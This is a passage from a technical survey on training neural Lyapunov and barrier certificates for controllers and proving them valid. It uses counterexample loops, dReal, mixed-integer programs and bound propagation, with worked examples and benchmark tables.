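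The condition |x| ≥ r is needed because V and its Lie derivative are both zero at the target, where a solver with a numerical tolerance cannot distinguish a valid function from an invalid one. The proof therefore shows convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target. Chang and colleagues describe disturbances of that size as physically insignificant. By their formula, r is 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for their other systems. For a robot whose proof extends only to a distance of 0.5, an r of 0.1 is a fifth of the radius.

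### Searching for violations and ruling them out

Finding one violation is much easier than proving that there are none. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes the usual fast search. The search starts from a large batch of states, moves each one by gradient descent to reduce the margin of the condition, and projects any state that leaves the region back onto it. A state with a negative margin refutes the candidate. If the search finds none, the candidate may still be wrong, since every descent may have ended in a local minimum.

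The verifier in the tutorial runs this search first. It then computes a guaranteed bound on the margin over the whole region and, if the bound is too loose, splits the region into smaller boxes and bounds each one. It reports the condition as verified, false, or, if time runs out, unknown. Training can run the quick search in every round and the complete check only at the end. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) describes work by Yang and colleagues in 2024 that follows this plan.

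In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a large language model as the learner instead of a neural network. The model proposes a certificate as a formula and receives the states that violate it. They first screen proposals on sampled states, then require SMT solvers or the proof assistant Lean to prove every condition. The system verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, 17.1 percentage points more than a single proposal without feedback. If the SMT solver dReal finds a solution only up to its tolerance, they count the result as inconclusive rather than as a counterexample.

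### Results of the original loop and of Fossil

Chang and colleagues ran their loop on four systems. The times are presumably in seconds.

| System | State variables | Training iterations | Training time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 430 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Wheeled vehicle following a path | 2 | 610 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 3,000 | 1,455 | 51 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 458 |

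The reported regions of attraction are 300 to 600% larger than with LQR. For the pendulum, the learned function satisfies the Lyapunov conditions up to a distance of 6 from the target. The LQR region is an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1, and the sums-of-squares region has diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. These figures compare only the proven regions, and a controller may well work outside its proven region.

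The comparison with sums of squares is hard to interpret. The pendulum was the only system on which the sum-of-squares function passed dReal's check, yet Chang and colleagues also show trajectories that start inside its region and leave it. That cannot happen in a sublevel set on which the Lyapunov conditions hold, so the region they plotted must differ from the one dReal checked. For the ducted fan and the linked robots, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly after training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, which weakens the guarantee for the two hardest systems in the table.

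Fossil is a general tool built on the counterexample loop. Its first version found Lyapunov and barrier functions for systems without a controller to learn. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) adds learned controllers, discrete-time systems and combined tasks such as reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The controller has its own loss term, which is lower when the closed-loop system moves each state towards the origin and does not depend on the certificate.

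Edwards and colleagues tested Fossil 2.0 on 17 problems with two to eight state variables, running each ten times from different random initial weights. Between 70 and 100% of runs succeeded, depending on the problem, and average times ranged from 0.2 to 124 seconds. The slowest problem, a safety problem with eight state variables, also had the lowest success rate. Run times can depend heavily on the initial weights. One problem with three state variables took between 1.3 and 312 seconds, with an average of 42 seconds, of which training took 0.03 seconds. Fossil's networks have at most a few dozen neurons, and it usually spends nearly all its time on the proof, whereas training took most of the time in Chang and colleagues' experiments.

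The details of the loop also affect how often training succeeds. On one barrier problem, the success rate rose from 10% to 100% between two versions that used the same network. Edwards and colleagues credit a better loss, better communication between the learner and the checker, and more efficient code.

### Leaving less for the checker to prove

Some conditions can hold by construction. Fossil omits the constant offsets in its Lyapunov networks and uses activation functions that are zero at zero, so V(0) = 0 for any weights and the term V(0)² is unnecessary. Positivity can come for free as well. For any network φ and any c > 0, the function

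V(x) = |φ(x) - φ(0)|² + c|x|²

is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, which leaves only the decrease condition to train and check. The controller in *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) clamps its output to the actuator limits, so it cannot request an impossible input.

The loop can also ignore states outside the region that the guarantee covers. That region is a sublevel set {V < c}, but verifiers work on boxes, and a sublevel set seldom fills its box. Li and colleagues warn that checking that V decreases over the entire box is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists. In discrete time, they require that at every state x in the box, either V(x) ≥ c, or V decreases by a fixed fraction and the next state stays in the box. In continuous time, a second condition requires the motion to point inwards wherever the sublevel set touches a face of the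 box.

If the training loss also exempts states outside the sublevel set, training can satisfy it by shrinking that set to almost nothing. The loss then needs a term that rewards size, such as the one Chang and colleagues add. *Neural Lyapunov Redesign* (2020) enlarges the stability region more directly, by iteratively redesigning both the controller and the Lyapunov function.

### Training on cells instead of points

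Certified training replaces the sampled states with boxes, called cells, that together cover the region. For each cell, a verifier computes an upper bound on the worst violation inside it, and training minimises the average of these bounds wherever they are positive. Gradient descent can reduce the bounds because bound propagation consists of ordinary matrix operations, which can be differentiated with respect to the network's weights.

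In the running example with V = x², the slope 2x lies between 1 and 1.2 on the cell from 0.5 to 0.6, and the closed-loop velocity -0.5x lies between -0.3 and -0.25. Their product is at most -0.25, so V decreases throughout the cell. On the cell from -0.1 to 0.1, the slope lies between -0.2 and 0.2 and the velocity between -0.05 and 0.05, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 0.01, even though V does not increase anywhere in the cell. The bound is positive because the calculation treats the slope and the velocity as independent. Splitting the cell at zero reduces the bound to 0, which is the true maximum.

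Li and colleagues split cells during training for this reason. When gradient descent cannot remove the positive bound on a cell, they replace the cell in the training set with its two halves. They keep the counterexample loss as a safeguard, and searching small cells also makes violations easier to find. They mainly criticize the plain counterexample loop for usually needing carefully designed starting weights and because it may produce networks that are hard to verify. They report that, on a planar quadrotor, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

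Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, remove the separate check altogether. They use the older barrier certificate B of Prajna and Jadbabaie, but require a strict decrease wherever B = 0. Their loss has one part for each of the three conditions on B:

- max(0, m - lower bound of B over the unsafe set),
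- max(0, upper bound of B over the starting set),
- the sum, over cells that cover the states with B = 0, of max(0, m + upper bound of the Lie derivative over the cell),

where m is a small positive margin. The bounds hold for every state in each set, so a total loss of zero proves the system safe, and training can stop there. The states with B = 0 move whenever the weights change. In every training step, the algorithm therefore splits the state space again and discards the pieces that provably contain no zero of B.

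The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 problems with two to nine state variables, with average times from 0.5 to 19 seconds on a laptop. The table compares it with Fossil on seven of these problems.

| Problem | State variables | Network in set-based training | Set-based time | Fossil time and success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | one linear layer | 0.5 s | 9.9 s, 100% |
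| Linear | 6 | one linear layer | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 70% |
| Linear | 8 | one linear layer | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 80% |
| Polynomial ("Lyapunov") | 3 | one hidden layer of 8 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s, 100% |
| Polynomial ("Darboux") | 2 | one hidden layer of 8 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s, 90% |
| With an exponential and a sine | 2 | two hidden layers of 5 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s, 100% |
| With sines | 9 | one linear layer | 1.1 s | 1.6 s, 100% |

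Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that their approach scales well with dimension, but their run times are weaker evidence for this than they appear. In every problem with more than three state variables, B is a single linear layer, so a hyperplane separates the safe states from the unsafe ones. The problem that needed the deepest network has only two state variables, and the method took far longer than Fossil to solve it. All 13 systems have known equations and no controller to train.

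### When the loop does not end

Edwards and colleagues state that their procedure is not guaranteed to terminate. They stop a run that has not finished after 25 rounds, or 100 for two of the combined tasks, and count it as a failure. The cause of such a failure is usually unclear, because very different problems can all keep the loss above zero or lead the checker to keep finding counterexamples.

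One possible reason is that the chosen network cannot represent a certificate. For instance, a single linear layer can never be a Lyapunov function, since it cannot be zero at the target and positive on both sides. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found a similar limit on the problem with an exponential, where a single linear layer never succeeded within 10,000 passes. A larger network does not always help. On the linear problem with four state variables, a single layer always succeeded in about a second, while a network with two hidden layers of five neurons succeeded in only 30 to 50% of runs and took minutes.

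Long and colleagues relax the condition instead of enlarging the network. V may rise at some steps as long as a weighted average of its next M values lies below its current value. They report larger verified regions than with the one-step condition when they train the controller and certificate together. If the dynamics model is learned, however, the M values come from M successive predictions, and their errors accumulate.

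Repairing one violation can also create another, because the same weights shape V everywhere. In the earlier example, correcting the slope at 0.95 may create a new violation at 0.93. Training can also get stuck because dReal's tolerance allows it to return a state that does not truly violate the condition. The loss at that state is already zero, so it contributes no gradient, and the next check may return the same state. A loss that requires a small margin, as in set-based training, still provides a gradient in such cases.

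Sometimes the controller's inputs are too weak, as in the running example, where they must stay between -0.4 and 0.4. If the loop must certify the whole interval from -1 to 1, the checker will keep returning states near the ends, however large the networks are. Exempting states where V ≥ c lets the region shrink to less than 0.8 on either side of 0, where a certificate exists.

Termination guarantees exist for simpler certificates. Chang and colleagues cite earlier loops that search over polynomials. Suppose V is a weighted sum of k fixed functions, and the dynamics and controller are also fixed. At any given state, both Lyapunov conditions are then linear inequalities in the k coefficients. Suppose also that the coefficients lie between -1 and 1, and that the learner always proposes the centre of gravity of the coefficient vectors that satisfy all inequalities so far. Each true counterexample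 then removes a half-space containing the proposal, which leaves at most 63% of the volume by a theorem of Branko Grünbaum.

If some valid coefficient vector has only valid vectors within distance s of it, the volume of the remaining candidates can never fall below that of a ball of radius s. For k = 10 and s = 0.01, this allows at most 113 counterexamples. If the checker finds more, the loop can stop, because no certificate of that form has this much slack.

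The argument fails for a neural certificate because the hidden weights enter the conditions nonlinearly. The weights that satisfy an inequality no longer form a convex set, so a cut through the set's centre has no guaranteed effect. Freezing the hidden layers and training only the last one would restore the guarantee for those particular hidden layers. Learning the controller as well would break it again, because the Lie derivative would then contain products of the controller's coefficients and those of V. Each dReal check still terminates, but the number of checks has no bound.

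### With the dynamics model in the loop

The loop hardly changes if the dynamics model is trained beforehand and frozen. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* represents the dynamics by such a network, f_hat, which replaces f in the loss and in the formula given to the checker. The linear approximation for LQR comes from the derivatives of f_hat at the target. *Neural Lyapunov Redesign* mentions a two-player scheme from 2020, in which one player learns the Lyapunov function and the region of attraction while the other learns the system's equations.

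When the dynamics model is trained along with the certificate, the loss also includes the model's prediction error on recorded data. A counterexample can be used in the certificate loss immediately, but it is only a state, with no measurement of what the real system does there. It therefore provides no information about the real dynamics unless someone runs an experiment at that state, which may be close to the unsafe set.

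The gradient of the certificate loss also reaches the weights of f_hat through the Lie derivative. Training can then remove a violation by changing the model instead of the controller or V, which can distort the model. The engineer can block this gradient so that only the prediction error trains f_hat.

The checker's formula now also contains the model network, so it changes with every update of f_hat. A proof for one version of the model does not cover the next, and a state that refuted an earlier candidate may no longer violate the certificate conditions. Old counterexamples can stay in the training set because they have no labels that could go out of date, but the complete check has to come after the last change to any of the networks.

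## How a verifier proves that a neural certificate holds for a model

When training stops, the certificate, the controller and the model are fixed networks, and a verifier has to prove one inequality about them:

F(x) > 0 for every x in a box.

A verifier checks the sign of a function F over a box, which gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit. For a Lyapunov function in discrete time, F(x) = V(x) - V(x_next), where x_next is the state that the model predicts when the controller acts on x. In continuous time, F is the negative of the Lie derivative of V. For a barrier function, F is ∇h(x) · f_hat(x, π(x)) + α(h(x)). Computing F involves running the controller on the state, the model on the state and input, and the certificate on the result. F is therefore a deep network, and in discrete time it contains V twice.

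A network with one neuron is enough to compare the methods. Let

F(x) = ReLU(x) - 0.5x + 0.3

on the box from -1 to 1. Left of zero, F equals 0.3 - 0.5x, and right of zero it equals 0.3 + 0.5x. Its minimum is 0.3, at x = 0, so the claim is true. With a thousand neurons there may be far too many such pieces to list. Deciding the question for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact algorithm can take exponential time in the worst case.

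### SMT solvers and the ball around the target

As in the training loop, an SMT solver searches the box for a state with F(x) ≤ 0. Chang et al. and Zhou et al. both used dReal, which essentially works with intervals. It computes a range for each term over a box, discards the box if the ranges rule out such a state, and otherwise narrows or splits it.

On the whole box of the example, ReLU(x) is at least 0 and -0.5x is at least -0.5, which guarantees only that F is at least -0.2. Splitting the box at zero raises the lower bound to 0.3 on the left half. On the right half it stays at -0.2, because the two terms are bounded separately even though both depend on the same x. Splitting the right half at 0.5 gives lower bounds of 0.05 between 0 and 0.5 and 0.3 between 0.5 and 1, which completes the proof.

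dReal answers either "unsatisfiable", which proves the claim, or "δ-satisfiable", which means that some state violates it up to the tolerance δ. Suppose that the constant in the example is 0.0005 instead of 0.3, and δ is 0.001. F is still positive everywhere, but dReal may return x = 0 as a possible violation. The engineer can evaluate F at the returned state. A clearly negative value refutes the certificate, and a value near zero leaves the question open. Over the real numbers, no algorithm can decide every formula that contains sines, but with the tolerance dReal can always answer on a bounded region.

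The tolerance δ also determines how large a ball the engineer has to exclude around the target. In the running example, with V = x² and the closed loop x' = -0.5x, the Lie derivative is -x². The violation condition, -x² ≥ 0, holds only at the target itself. With an error of δ it becomes -x² ≥ -δ, which holds wherever |x| is at most the square root of δ. For δ = 0.001 that radius is about 0.032, and if the excluded ball is smaller, dReal may return a state just outside it. To make the radius ten times smaller, the engineer has to make δ a hundred times smaller.

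A learned model gives a second reason to exclude a ball around the target, because a fitted network rarely predicts exactly zero motion there. If the model's closed loop is x' = -0.5x + 0.01, the state settles at 0.02 instead of 0. V = x² increases between 0 and 0.02, so no precision setting removes the violation. The engineer can correct the model so that the target is an exact equilibrium, or exclude a ball around 0 that contains 0.02.

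*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) shows what a proof that excludes the ball still guarantees. Outside the ball, V is positive and falls by at least ζ at every step. If V starts at 1 and ζ is 0.001, the state must reach the ball within 1,000 steps, because V would otherwise stop being positive. With the paper's step length of 0.05 seconds, that takes at most 50 seconds. The state may then leave the ball again, since the verifier proved nothing inside it, but the Lipschitz constants of the system, V and the controller limit how far it can move in one step. If the ball is small enough and the controller's input at the target is close to the one that holds the system there, the state keeps returning to the ball and stays within a slightly larger set, which shrinks as the ball does.

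In continuous time, Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set of V instead of a ball. Under their conditions, trajectories enter this set in finite time and never leave it, whereas they may leave a ball. Other work keeps the target in the box but allows small violations of the decrease condition.

Wu and colleagues leave out the states within 0.1 of the target in every coordinate. They report that these states make up 0.01% of the verified region for a cart-pole (a cart balancing a pole), which has four state variables, and 0.0001% for a planar drone, which has six. These percentages understate the gap, which is a tenth as wide as the region because the region extends only 1.0 in each direction. The region of attraction is smaller than the verified region, with an average size of 0.021 for the cart-pole. If that is a volume (the corresponding figure for the pendulum is an area), it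 equals that of a box only about 1.9 times as wide as the gap.

### Mixed-integer programs

The second family uses the fact that a ReLU neuron has only two modes. Let z be the neuron's input and z' its output, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. A binary variable a, which is 0 or 1, records the mode:

z' ≥ 0, z' ≥ z, z' ≤ Ua, z' ≤ z - L(1 - a).

With a = 1, the constraints force z' = z. With a = 0, they force z' = 0 and z ≤ 0. All four constraints are linear, and so are the maps between layers, so the search for a state with F(x) ≤ 0 becomes a mixed-integer linear program with one binary variable per neuron. The solver first lets every a take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program and a lower bound on F. If the bound is too low to rule out such a state, the solver picks one variable and solves the problem twice, with that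 variable fixed at 0 and then at 1.

The one-neuron example doesn't need this branching. Averaging z' ≥ 0 and z' ≥ x gives z' ≥ 0.5x, which implies that F is at least 0.3.

Whether the proof is valid depends on L and U. If U is 0.5 in the example, the constraints exclude every state above 0.5, and the verifier would miss a violation there. Very large values are safe in theory, but they loosen the linear program and cause numerical trouble. With U at a million, a solver that accepts a = 0.00001 as zero lets a switched-off neuron output 10. Wu and colleagues compute L and U by passing intervals forward through the network.

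*Lyapunov-Stable Neural-Network Control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) verified discrete-time Lyapunov conditions for dynamics given as a network with leaky ReLU neurons, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. These neurons also have two modes, so the certificate, the controller and the model all fit into the program without approximation, apart from a small tolerance near the target. Wu and colleagues object that real systems are rarely neural networks. For a learned model the assumption holds by definition, so the objection applies to the gap between the model and the real system, which no verifier of the model can measure.

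Wu and colleagues extend the approach to known equations with terms such as sines. They divide the region into boxes and bound the dynamics on each box above and below with linear functions. A Lipschitz constant λ is enough to construct these bounds, since each output changes by at most λ times the summed coordinate distances from a corner of the box. Where the equations are monotone and convex or concave, they use tighter linear bounds. The solver may return a state that violates the condition only because the bounds are loose. The algorithm then splits the box and tries again, so it refines the bounds only where needed.

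Discrete time also complicates the choice of the sublevel set. A continuous trajectory must cross the edge of the verified region to leave it, so it stays inside if V is higher on the edge than at the start. A discrete trajectory can jump over the edge and land outside at a state where V is low. Wu and colleagues therefore compute how far one step can go and take the minimum of V over the band that extends that distance beyond the edge.

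They compared their mixed-integer program with dReal inside the same training algorithm, and the times reported here include training. On the pendulum, the dReal version finished in 6.0 seconds on average and the mixed-integer version in 8.1. On a path-following vehicle, which also has two state variables, the dReal version needed 421 seconds from a linear starting controller and succeeded in 60% of runs, while the mixed-integer version needed 9.8 seconds and succeeded in all of them. The dReal version did not succeed on the cart-pole within two hours or on the drone within 24 hours. The mixed-integer version succeeded on both in every run.

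### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Bound propagation replaces each nonlinear step with two straight lines, one below it and one above. If the input z of a ReLU neuron lies between L and U on the box, with L negative and U positive, the upper line rises from 0 at z = L to U at z = U. Any line αz with slope α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line.

In the example ReLU(x) has a positive weight, so only its lower line matters for a lower bound on F:

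- With α = 0, F is at least 0.3 - 0.5x, whose minimum on the box is -0.2, at x = 1.
- With α = 1, F is at least 0.3 + 0.5x, whose minimum is also -0.2, at x = -1.
- With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and F is at least 0.3, which proves the claim.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN treats these slopes as parameters and can adjust them by gradient steps to raise the bound. The "alpha" in its name refers to the slopes, and the "beta" refers to additional parameters it uses when splitting a neuron into its two modes.

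Splitting the box at zero also proves the claim. On each half, the neuron stays in one mode, so both lines equal the function and the minimum is 0.3 for any α.

In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. F is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer. To get a lower bound, the verifier replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. That leaves a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. The verifier repeats the step until only the state variables remain, and the result has the form F(x) ≥ a · x + b. Over a box, the right side is smallest at a corner, which the signs of a determine. To construct the lines, the verifier needs a range for each neuron's input, which it finds by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation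 in one backward pass to that of computing a gradient.

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals because they keep track of the state variable that different terms share. Take V(x) = |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), and a model whose closed loop is x_next = 0.9x. Let F(x) = V(x) - V(x_next). On the box from 0.5 to 1, V(x) is at least 0.5 and V(x_next) is at most 0.9, so intervals only show that F is at least -0.4. Linear bounds give F(x) ≥ x - 0.9x = 0.1x, which is at least 0.05. Proving that F is positive for all states from 0.1 to 1 takes 22 boxes with intervals and one with linear bounds.

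If the bound for a box is still negative, the verifier splits the box and bounds both halves, a method called branch and bound. A simple rule is to split the longest side. Li and colleagues usually split the side with the largest product of length and slope in a, since the bound is most sensitive to it. Smaller boxes tend to give tighter bounds because curved functions are closer to straight on them and fewer ReLU neurons switch mode inside them. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at the same time.

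The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving every side of a six-dimensional box once produces 64 boxes, and halving every side four times produces almost 17 million. The method is practical only because most boxes need few splits.

When the claim covers only a sublevel set {V < c}, the verifier can discard a sub-box once it shows that V decreases throughout the box or that V ≥ c throughout it. If V stops decreasing just beyond the level c, the verifier has to split repeatedly along that boundary, because a box that contains both points with V < c and points where V does not decrease meets neither condition.

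### Bounding the gradient for barrier functions

In continuous time, the barrier condition contains ∇h, so the verifier needs bounds on the network's gradient as well as on h. Bounds on h do not bound ∇h, because a function with small values can still have steep slopes.

By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one matrix per layer. Each matrix is the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions at the current state. The slope of a hyperbolic tangent, for example, varies between 0 and 1. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) enclose these slopes between lines too and multiply the layers' matrices together one at a time, starting at the output. Multiplying the gradient by the dynamics then gives the Lie derivative.

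A product of two varying quantities is not linear, so the verifier needs lines for it. Suppose that p is at least p_min and q is at least q_min. Then (p - p_min)(q - q_min) is never negative, and multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p_min q + q_min p - p_min q_min.

The upper limits of p and q give a second lower bound in the same way, and any weighted average of the two bounds is also a lower bound. Garth McCormick published this relaxation in 1976.

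In the running example, h = 1 - x² and α(h) = h, so the left side of the barrier condition is x² + (1 - x²), which is 1 everywhere. On the box from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic bounds each term between 0 and 1, so it proves only that the sum is at least 0. The term x² is the product of the gradient -2x and the velocity -0.5x. Its two McCormick lower bounds are 2x - 1 and 0, and their average is x - 0.5. The line 1 - x is a lower bound on 1 - x² over this box. Adding the two lines gives 0.5, so the verifier proves half of the true margin without splitting the box. Vertovec and colleagues weight the two McCormick bounds equally in all their experiments.

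For a control barrier function, the verifier must also show that some allowed input u satisfies the condition. The condition is linear in u, so the best input always lies at a corner of the allowed set. Li and colleagues take the maximum over all corners, of which there are 16 for four motors with independent limits. Vertovec and colleagues choose the better limit for each motor separately, which takes only four comparisons.

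One verifier divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions) instead of boxes, and splits each undecided simplex along its longest edge. The argument for this is that the barrier condition couples the state variables, so splits along the axes help less. The verifier refutes the certificate if the upper bound on the condition is negative at a state where h is certainly non-negative.

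On a graphics card with 6 GB of memory, the method verified all six benchmark networks. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. dReal ran out of time on two others. The method's longest run, at 2,147 seconds, also involved two layers of 64 neurons, but it had to examine three million regions. A network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons needed only 9,142 regions and 145 seconds. Each region took about 16 milliseconds for this larger network and less than one millisecond in the longest run, so the number of regions affected the total time more than network size did.

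ReLU networks pose a separate problem because they have no gradient where a neuron switches on or off. Some earlier verifiers treated the slope of a ReLU as a step function and used it to check the usual condition. Ren, Xue and colleagues consider this assumption too weak to prove invariance and replace it with an exact condition in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (AAAI 2026).

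A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions with flat sides, so there h(x) = w · x + b for some vector w. The boundary h = 0 of the safe set therefore consists of flat pieces. Under mild assumptions on the set, it is forward invariant if and only if

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every point of every piece, with the w that belongs to its region. Pieces must have the full dimension of the boundary, so a region that touches it only at a corner does not count. An earlier exact condition also required a check of every combination of regions that meet at a point, up to 1,023 combinations for ten regions.

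The algorithm starts from one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and halves the distance between them until it finds a region that the boundary crosses. It then moves to neighbouring regions through the sides that the boundary crosses, until it finds no new ones. This finds every piece if the boundary is connected. On each piece, a numerical optimiser first searches for a point where w · f(x) is negative, which would refute the certificate. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

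Ren and colleagues determined whether the certificate was valid in all 24 of their test cases and found 7 invalid, including the largest network for three of the four systems. The earlier exact method verified 5 of the 24, was inconclusive on 13 and ran out of memory on the other 6.

### Problem sizes and the cost of a learned model

The table gives the largest reported cases. The times are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues' times cover whole training runs and the other papers' times cover only the check.

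| Method | Source | State variables | Certificate network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dReal | run by Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 across the benchmarks | tanh, 64-64 | 635 s and 1,820 s; timeout on a third |
| Linear bound propagation | Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 across the benchmarks | tanh, 64-64 | 1.7 to 2,147 s |
| Linear bound propagation | Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 across the benchmarks | tanh, 128-256-128 | 145 s |
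| Mixed-integer program | Wu and colleagues | 2 | ReLU, size not given | 8 to 14 s, with training |
| Mixed-integer program | Wu and colleagues | 4 | ReLU, size not given | up to 1.6 h, with training |
| Mixed-integer program | Wu and colleagues | 6 | ReLU, size not given | 13 h on average, with training |
| Exact ReLU condition | Ren and colleagues | 2 | ReLU, 96-96 | 774 s |
| Exact ReLU condition | Ren and colleagues | 3 | ReLU, 96-96 | 19,686 s |
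| Exact ReLU condition | Ren and colleagues | 4 | ReLU, 24-24 | 22,571 s |
| Exact ReLU condition | Ren and colleagues | 6 | ReLU, 12-12 | 31,113 s |

Under the exact condition, verifying a system with six state variables took about 40 times as much computation as verifying one with two, even though the six-variable system's network had 24 neurons and the other had 192. Walking robots have dozens of state variables, far more than any system in the table.

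All these systems have known equations, so the table does not show how much computation a learned model adds. In a mixed-integer program, every ReLU neuron of the model adds a binary variable. If V has 32 neurons, the controller 16 and the model 64, the decrease condition has 144 binary variables, because V appears in it twice. But the program no longer needs linear enclosures of the dynamics.

In principle, bound propagation works the same way on a learned model. Vertovec and colleagues bound known dynamics by a Taylor expansion with an error term, and they note that networks for f and g can be bounded by the same procedure as h. The bounds may be looser, though. The pendulum equation has one nonlinear function, the sine, but a 64-neuron network that approximates the equation has up to 64 nonlinear steps, each with its own relaxation error. For the exact ReLU condition, a ReLU model would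 be linear on smaller pieces of the boundary. A linear program could check each piece, but there would be more pieces to check.

The closest thing to a measurement of the effect of using a learned model comes from a comparison by Wu and colleagues. On the pendulum with limited torque, the method of Zhou and colleagues, which learns the dynamics and verifies with dReal, took 821 seconds on average and succeeded in 30% of runs. The method of Chang and colleagues, which uses the true equations and the same solver, took 519 seconds and succeeded in 20%. It also had to cover a larger region, so the difference can't be attributed to the learned model alone.

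A verifier can handle learned models with many more state variables when it does not have to cover the whole state space. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers*, Shen and Chou (2026) enclose all states that a robot can reach from a small set around its current one. They combine bound propagation through the networks with polynomial enclosures of the motion, and test the method in up to 72 dimensions. Their guarantee covers a finite number of steps from that set, whereas a certificate covers every starting state in its region for all time.

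### Soundness, completeness and rounding

A verifier is sound if it never approves an invalid certificate. It is complete if it eventually proves every valid certificate and refutes every invalid one. An incomplete verifier can leave a valid certificate unproved.

dReal's "unsatisfiable" is a sound proof, but its other answer may be inconclusive. If the dynamics are polynomial and h is a ReLU network, Ren and colleagues can use a different SMT solver, Z3, whose algebraic method decides the question exactly in both directions. A mixed-integer program is also sound and complete in exact arithmetic if every network in F, including the model, uses ReLU neurons.

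Bound propagation without splitting is sound but incomplete. With splitting, it eventually proves any claim that holds with a positive margin, because the relaxation error shrinks as the boxes get smaller. Without a margin, it may never finish. If we remove the constant 0.3 from the one-neuron example, F becomes 0.5|x|, which is zero at x = 0, so no box containing that point can have a positive lower bound.

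A proof can also be wrong because an optimiser stopped too early. Under the earlier exact method for ReLU barriers, a certificate counted as valid if the smallest value of w · f(x) that the optimiser found was not negative. For nonlinear dynamics, the optimiser may return a local minimum and miss a negative value elsewhere, which would invalidate the proof. Ren and colleagues use the optimiser's result as a proof only for linear systems, where it finds the true minimum.

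Rounding errors can make any method that uses floating-point numbers unreliable. In single precision, the usual format on graphics processors, the representable numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. If V is close to 1,000 and changes by 0.00001 in a step, the old and new values can both round to the same number, so the computed difference is zero whether V rose or fell.

Researchers have used such errors to produce false proofs for image classifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a verifier that is complete in theory. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what such a verifier computed. To illustrate, a network that adds a billion to its input and later subtracts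 it returns the input in exact arithmetic, but returns zero in single precision for any input between -30 and 30. Both papers use deliberately constructed cases, and a certificate from ordinary training is less likely to contain such extreme numbers. But its margins can be very small, especially where V is flat, so rounding errors can still matter.

Interval arithmetic avoids false proofs by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but it is slower. A faster precaution is to require F(x) > m for a margin m well above the expected rounding error, although this is a proof only if there is a proven bound on that error. The controller on the machine also rounds, so the network that runs differs slightly from the one in the proof. A condition that holds for all systems near the model can cover both this difference and the model's own error.

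## Conditions that hold for every system close to the model

A robust condition is a Lyapunov or barrier condition that holds for every system close enough to the model. To write one, an engineer needs a bound ε on the distance between the real rate of change f(x, u) and the model's prediction f_hat(x, u) at every state and input in the region. Engineers usually derive this bound from measured errors and an assumption about how fast f can change between measurements.

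### The barrier condition

Write d for the unknown difference f - f_hat. The real rate of change of h is

∇h(x) · f = ∇h(x) · f_hat + ∇h(x) · d.

Nobody knows the last term, but it has a lower limit. The product of two vectors is smallest when they point in opposite directions, and then it equals minus the product of their lengths. So ∇h(x) · d is at least -ε|∇h(x)|, where |∇h(x)| is the length, or norm, of the gradient. The real system therefore satisfies the barrier condition whenever the model satisfies

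∇h(x) · f_hat(x, π(x)) - ε|∇h(x)| ≥ -α(h(x)).

Zhao, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Robust Quadratic Programs using Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, state this condition for errors that may change with time as well as with the state, so ε can also cover gusts of wind. If only the length of the error is bounded, no weaker condition would be enough, because an error of length ε could point directly against the gradient and make the real rate of h equal the left side.

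In the running example, the model's closed loop is x' = -0.5x and h = 1 - x². At the boundary x = 1, the model's rate of h is 1 and the gradient has length 2. The condition becomes 1 - 2ε ≥ 0, so the certificate holds for errors up to 0.5. Elsewhere in the interval the condition is 1 - 2ε|x| ≥ 0, which is easier to satisfy.

The tolerance of 0.5 is the speed at which the model's state moves inwards at x = 1. In general, dividing the model's rate of change of h on the boundary by |∇h| gives the speed at which the state moves inwards, and an error smaller than that speed cannot reverse the motion. Multiplying h by ten does not change the tolerance, because the rate of change of h and |∇h| both grow tenfold. Increasing the tolerance requires a controller that pushes inwards harder or a differently shaped safe set.

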